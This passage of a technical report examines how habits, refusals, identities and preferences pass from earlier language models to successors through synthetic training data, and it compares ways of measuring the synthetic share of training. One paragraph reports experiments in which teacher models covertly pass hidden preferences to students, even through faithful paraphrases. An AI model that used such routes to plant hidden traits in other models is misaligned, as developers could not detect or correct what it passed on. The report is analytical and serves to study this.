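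OpenAI then describes how imitation can reinforce such a habit. The model writes more answers that mention goblins, developers reuse some of them as fine-tuning data, and training on that data makes such answers even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

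This is good evidence that the habit persisted from one model to the next, but weaker evidence of how it was passed on. GPT-5.4 could have written the examples, since it is the only generator OpenAI names for GPT-5.5 and its answers mentioned these creatures unusually often. But OpenAI doesn't say who or what wrote them. It also doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained without the examples, so the reward may still account for much of the increase.

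#### Refusals and names

Refusals and statements about who made a model are also text to imitate, so they can spread in the same way, even when the prompt isn't about them. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Many of the questions and answers it produced were nearly identical to examples from its post-training data. Searching for matching strings would have missed at least nine tenths of them, because small details such as the numbers in a multiple-choice question had changed.

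Training on a generator's output can therefore mean training partly on the data its developer used. If that data included an answer such as "I am an assistant made by company A", company B's model could learn to say the same. This can happen without a deliberate synthetic dataset, because ordinary web pages can contain chatbots' answers, as DeepSeek found. Safety behaviour can also carry over, as o3-mini's guidelines did to Phi-4-reasoning.

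### What later training can overwrite

A developer that notices a habit can usually act on it by filtering the data, rewarding different behaviour or adding examples of the answer it wants, such as the model's correct name. It can also rewrite the training text, as DeepSeek did when it replaced R1-Zero's "we" with "I".

To remove the habit, OpenAI took away the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had to distinguish between these words, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed the model not to mention the creatures in Codex, its coding tool. This instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but leaves it in the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

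Rare topics are harder to restore. If the generator no longer writes about them, more of its text won't help, so the developer needs human-written text or another generator that still covers them.

Hidden preferences are even harder to detect, because the developer may not know what to look for. Testing the generator first helps but is not enough. In their on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated the preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups showed about the same preference when tested, but the teachers trained on documents that stated it at the end passed on substantially more of it.

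## What share of the training signal comes from earlier models

How much a successor can pick up from a generator depends partly on what share of its training came from that generator. Different measures of this share can give very different figures for the same model. For example, almost none of Olmo 3's pretraining text is deliberately synthetic, but language models helped select about 99% of it.

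### Six measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token share | Tokens a model wrote, counting repeats | Selecting and scoring by models |
| Share of unique tokens | Distinct tokens a model wrote | How often training repeats them |
| Share of loss-bearing tokens | Model-written tokens among those the successor learns to predict | The effect of model-written prompts |
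| Share selected by a model | Tokens that passed a filter a model helped to build | How strict the filter was |
| Share of updates scored by a teacher | Training steps that use a teacher's probabilities as the target | How large the steps were |
| Influence on behaviour | How the successor changes without the generator's data | Effects that the chosen tests don't measure |

The first two measures differ because some data is repeated during training. In Phi-4's pretraining, generated exercises and rewritten web pages made up 18% of the distinct tokens but 55% of the tokens processed, counting repeats.

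Counting only the tokens that contribute to the loss can raise or lower the share written by earlier models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes 1.2 million fine-tuning examples about RTL, the code engineers use to design chips. Models wrote the specifications and added faults for debugging exercises, but the correct answers were existing code from open repositories. If NVIDIA left the prompts out of the loss, as is usual, the successor mainly learned to predict that existing code. In the chat data, GLM-5 wrote the answers and played the user, but only the last answer in each conversation counted towards the loss. If a conversation has ten equally long messages and a real user wrote the first, the model wrote 90% of all the tokens but 100% of those that count towards the loss.

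The 99% figure for Olmo 3 combines several kinds of selection. Web pages, 76% of the mix, went through a quality classifier trained on examples of good text, including collections of chatbot conversations. Gemma screened the academic papers (14%), and the code and mathematical web pages (9%) came from collections that classifiers had scored for quality. Some of these filters removed very little, so the figure is a better measure of how common model-based selection is than of how much it changed the data. But selection can also affect how often a page appears. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

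A teacher model can score all of the training data without writing any of it, as in the pretraining of the smaller Gemma 2 models. Counting updates also gives only a rough measure of the training signal, because updates vary in size. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, each update in the long-context stage used about 25 million tokens. Each update in on-policy distillation used 1,024 answers of up to 192,000 tokens each, so it could contain almost 200 million tokens or far fewer.

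#### Measuring influence directly

Influence on behaviour is closest to what most people want to know. In principle, a developer could measure it by training the model twice:

influence = score with the generator's data − score without it.

The difficulty is that different sources can teach the same thing. Suppose two generators each write a set of exercises on fractions:

| Training data | Score on fractions |
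|---|---|
| Neither set | 40% |
| Set A only | 70% |
| Set B only | 70% |
| Both sets | 70% |

Together the two sets add 30 points, but removing either one from the full data changes nothing, so each seems to have no influence. A fairer method averages each set's gain over every order in which the developer could add them, which gives each set 15 points. However, this requires results for every combination of sources, and the 20 synthetic sources in Olmo 3's mid-training mix have 1,048,576 combinations.

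Ettinger and colleagues used a test that needs less compute. They trained an existing checkpoint on 5B tokens from one source plus 5B tokens of web text, and compared it with a checkpoint trained on 10B tokens of web text. One source was a set of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from Reddit discussions. Adding it raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on grade-school mathematics from 22.4 to 21.2. In a similar test, new reasoning data raised the mathematics score from 18.4 to 26.8 but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. A generator's data can therefore raise one score and lower another, which makes its influence hard to express as a single percentage.

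### Calculating the token share

Token share is easier to calculate. For each stage of training, multiply the number of tokens by the fraction that a model wrote, then add up the results and divide by all the tokens seen:

token share = Σ (tokens in stage × synthetic fraction of stage) ÷ Σ (tokens in stage).

The 7B Olmo 3 model provides realistic stage sizes. Suppose that models wrote 30% of the pretraining text, 60% of the mid-training and long-context text, and 95% of the post-training text:

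| Stage | Tokens | Share of all tokens | Assumed synthetic fraction | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5,930B | 96.8% | 30% | 1,779B |
| Mid-training and long context | 150B | 2.4% | 60% | 90B |
| Post-training | 45B | 0.7% | 95% | 43B |
| All | 6,125B | 100% | 31% | 1,912B |

The total is 31%, close to the pretraining figure, because pretraining supplies nearly all the tokens. Raising the synthetic fraction of pretraining by ten percentage points would raise the total by 9.7 points. The same increase would add 0.24 points for mid-training and 0.07 for post-training. A developer that reports only the synthetic share of its post-training data therefore reveals almost nothing about the total.

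#### The actual figure for Olmo 3

The actual share of synthetic tokens in Olmo 3's training data is much lower, at about 2%. No source in its pretraining mix is labelled synthetic. In the mid-training mix, sources with that label supply 57.5B of 100B tokens. The long-context stage reused 33B tokens from the same mix, which would add 19B synthetic tokens if the proportions stayed the same. Even if models wrote all 45B tokens of post-training data, the synthetic total would be about 122B of 6,125B tokens.

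This estimate leaves out text that chatbots wrote and people then posted online. Olmo 3's web pages come from crawls up to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. If chatbots wrote 3% of the 4.5 trillion tokens of web text, they contributed 135 billion tokens, more than all the deliberately synthetic text. The quality classifier may have increased this share, because its examples of good text included chatbot conversations.

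The share also depends on whether transcription counts. The 805B tokens of academic papers in Olmo 3's pretraining mix came from PDFs, and the team converted nearly all of them to plain text with a model called olmOCR. Counting everything a model outputs would raise Olmo 3's token share from 2% to about 15%. That would be misleading for most purposes, because people wrote the papers, so a definition needs to exclude transcription explicitly.

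### Whether a few late tokens decide behaviour

Post-training accounts for less than 1% of Olmo 3's tokens but could largely determine how the model behaves. It comes last, so no later stage overwrites it. Its examples also consistently show an assistant answering a request, whereas pretraining text ranges from recipes to court opinions.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning used far fewer tokens than its pretraining, and it also made smaller updates to the parameters. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, peaked at 0.00025 in pretraining and 0.000015 in fine-tuning. If fine-tuning still has a large effect, larger updates don't explain it, and the pretrained model must already be close to the new behaviour.

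#### Changing the last 100B tokens

Ettinger and colleagues ran trials with different versions of the mid-training mix, which makes up 1.6% of the 7B model's tokens. One version left out mathematics, code and reasoning traces, and another left out general questions and instructions. The scores are averages over groups of tests:

| Mid-training mix | Science multiple choice | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
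| Without mathematics, code and reasoning | 66.3 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Without general questions and instructions | 62.5 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mix | 66.4 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Changing these tokens more than doubled the mathematics score and tripled the code score, but moved the science score by only about four points. This is good evidence that a small amount of late data can greatly affect some skills. The smaller change in science suggests that factual knowledge depends more on the trillions of earlier tokens, although both mixes contained ordinary web pages that could have kept the science scores close.

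Another of their experiments shows how strongly late data can affect the format of a model's answers. Chat data usually contains special tokens that mark where each message starts and ends. When the team included these tokens in a short mid-training run, the model began adding them to its answers. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49.4 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The model may have been nearly as good at mathematics as before, but its answers would have looked very different to a user.

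#### How much information post-training adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested a related claim, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly brings it out. They measured how much extra information a model needs to reach a given score:

complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model.

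The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Finding the shortest possible program is impossible in general. The researchers tried several methods and reported the shortest programs they found, so the true complexity could be lower.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the pretrained 32B Olmo 3 model to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 30%. A 7B model with random parameters never got past 1.1%, however long the program, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. The ability therefore came mostly from pretraining, and very little information was needed to bring out much of it.

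The pretrained 7B model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and about 25 million in following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had apparently given the model information that a user would otherwise have had to supply, although the result may partly reflect the overlap between the post-training data and the two tests.

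Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, and some of these results support them. For example, the pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of all its parameters.

The evidence suggests that a small number of tokens late in training can determine whether a model uses an ability and how it presents an answer. They can also greatly improve some skills, but they can't replace pretraining. None of these experiments measured values or personality. A low token share doesn't rule out a strong influence on the model's manner, because a generator that wrote only 0.7% of the training text could still have written every example of how the model should respond to a user.

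### The documented cases compared

Developers report different measures for different stages, so the percentages in this table are not directly comparable:

| Model or corpus | Stage | What the share measures | Share | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | Pretraining | Tokens seen | About 83% | Outside (GPT-3.5) for the part reused from phi-1 |
| Phi-4 | Pretraining | Tokens seen | 55% to 75% | Outside, with GPT-4o as the named teacher |
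| Nemotron-CC | Corpus for pretraining | Tokens in the corpus | 23% to 30% | Mistral NeMo, which NVIDIA helped to build |
| Trinity Large | Pretraining | Tokens generated, relative to the mix | About 40% | Not named |
| Llama 3 | Pretraining | Web text selected with a model's help | Not given | Llama 2, a predecessor, as a filter |
| Llama 3 | Post-training | Training data | Most | Mainly checkpoints and related Llama 3 models |
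| Nemotron-4 340B | Post-training | Training examples | Over 98% | Mixtral at first, then mainly checkpoints |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning | Tokens in the dataset | At least 94% | Mainly a checkpoint |

Two of the ranges reflect uncertainty about what counts as synthetic. Phi-4's 55% excludes code, and the share would be 75% if all its code were synthetic. Nemotron-CC's 30% uses NVIDIA's own count of synthetic tokens. That count may include 451B tokens of human passages, and the share would be about 23% without them.

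A high percentage can still be a small amount of text. Nemotron-4 340B used about 1.46 million examples in post-training. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.02% of its 9 trillion pretraining tokens. Phi-4's 55% amounts to 5.5 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much.

#### Tokens generated and tokens trained on

The Trinity Large figure compares the amount of text generated with the size of the mix, so it is not a true token share. The model was also trained on only 17 trillion of the mix's 20 trillion tokens.

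If each of the roughly 8 trillion generated tokens appeared once in the mix, the model would have seen about 6.8 trillion of them:

8T × (17T ÷ 20T) = 6.8T, or 40% of its training.

The figure could be lower if DatologyAI discarded some of the text or used it only for the two smaller Trinity models, which Sirovatka and colleagues trained on a separate 10-trillion-token mix. It could be higher if the mix repeated the best synthetic text, so 40% is a reasonable estimate but not an upper limit.

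### Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixture

NVIDIA divides Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data into 19 categories and gives a combined figure for five of them. Three contain filtered web pages of different quality, and two contain synthetic versions of web pages:

| Phase | Tokens | Share from these five categories | Tokens from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15T | About 49% | 7.35T |
| Second | 5T | About 38% | 1.9T |
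| Both | 20T | About 46% | 9.25T |

This sets limits on how much the rewritten web pages add to the model's token share. They add nothing if rephrased text counts as human writing because its content comes from a person's page, and up to 46 percentage points if it counts as the generator's because the generator chose the words. The true figure under the second definition must be lower, because some of the 9.25 trillion tokens are filtered human pages. If the proportions were the same as in Nemotron-CC, where about 30% of the tokens are synthetic, rewritten pages would add about 14 points. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA has since updated its data and may weight the categories differently.

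The better definition depends on the question. For studying a model's style, it makes sense to count rephrased text as the generator's, because the generator supplied most of the words. For tracing the origin of facts, it makes more sense to count it as human text, with some allowance for errors and additions. For studying how a generator's hidden preferences spread, the text should count as the generator's, because even faithful paraphrases passed those preferences on in small experiments.

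These limits apply only to web text. The other 54% of the pretraining data includes Wikipedia, academic papers, code, and synthetic exercises and questions, which count as model-written under either definition. The model-written share of all pretraining tokens must therefore be above zero and could exceed 46%.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the total. NVIDIA trained on 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens and then on 19,200 sequences of up to 515,000 tokens, for a total of at most 70B tokens, or 0.35% of the amount used in pretraining. The total for on-policy distillation is harder to estimate because that would also require the number of updates.

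### Dividing the total by generator

A model's total token share doesn't show how much it inherited from its predecessor. The total has several parts:

total = checkpoints + predecessors + outside generators + unidentified models.

DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data is the easiest to divide by source. A checkpoint from R1's own training wrote the reasoning examples, which make up 94% of the tokens, so finished earlier models such as DeepSeek-V3 wrote at most about 6%.

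#### Olmo 3

Most of the identifiable synthetic text in Olmo 3's mid-training mix came from other developers' models:

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen models, including QwQ | 12.2B |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 7.7B |
| Questions from Nemotron-CC, written with Mistral NeMo | 5.0B |
| Flan, which puts existing datasets into templates | 5.0B |
| Other sources | 27.6B |

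The "synthetic" label can be too broad, since it includes Flan, whose templates can be filled without a language model. Excluding Flan would reduce the labelled total from 57.5B to 52.5B.

OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, wrote tasks for Olmo 3's long-context training stage. Most long documents don't come with exercises, so the team added some to academic papers. A program divided each paper into sections, found important terms and collected short passages that mentioned them. OLMo 2 then used these to write tasks that require combining information from different places, and the team inserted the tasks into the papers. The resulting documents contain 8.0B tokens, or 0.13% of the tokens used to train the 7B base model. OLMo 2's own share must be smaller because people wrote the papers. Its tasks could still matter for handling long documents, since adding them improved results on that skill.

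#### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Other companies' models also wrote much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek models generated responses for 3.7 million mathematics examples and 370,000 terminal tasks, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 3.5 million competitive programming examples. For the chat data, NVIDIA's own reward model chose the best of several answers by GLM-5. This selection influenced what Nemotron learned but did not increase the share of tokens written by NVIDIA's models.

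These are counts of examples, so they don't show how the tokens divide between the generators. One set could have much longer answers or appear more often in training.

#### Several predecessors at once

OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators for GPT-6 Astra, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. At least one of the three named models must have written no more than a third of the synthetic text, but it isn't possible to tell which one, and another could have written almost all of it.

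Indirect inheritance complicates the calculation. Suppose GPT-5.5 wrote 10% of Astra's training tokens and GPT-5.4 wrote 10% of GPT-5.5's. A simple way to trace the older model's indirect contribution is to multiply the shares:

10% × 10% = 1%.

GPT-5.4's direct contribution to Astra would add to that. But the multiplication assumes that everything a model learned is equally likely to appear in its writing. If GPT-5.5 learned its answering style mainly from GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.4's indirect influence on Astra's style could be much greater than 1%.

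### What is possible to estimate for closed models

The disclosures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini 3 Pro family show that their training data included some synthetic text, but none of the three companies says how much.

The compute needed to generate text doesn't put a useful upper limit on the share either. At the rate Hugging Face achieved for FinePhrase with a 1.7B model, generating 5 trillion tokens would take about 150,000 GPU hours. With the 70B model used for ReWire, it would take about 4.4 million. Ettinger and colleagues needed roughly a million GPU hours to train the base version of their 32B model, so a large company could run either.

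Estimates for open models don't narrow the range for closed models much. The estimated share of tokens from earlier models is about 2% for Olmo 3 and 83% for phi-1.5, and there is no strong reason to assume a closed model is closer to one than the other. Estimating how much text a teacher model scored would require still more information, such as the number of distillation updates and the length of the answers.

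If a company published only the synthetic fraction of its pretraining text, outsiders could estimate the synthetic share of all its training tokens fairly closely. With Olmo 3's stage sizes, everything after pretraining accounts for 3.2% of the tokens, so the total could vary by at most 3.2 percentage points. The uncertainty would be greater for a model with much more reinforcement learning. If that stage supplied 20% of all tokens, it could add up to 20 points, but nearly all of that text would come from the model's own checkpoints.
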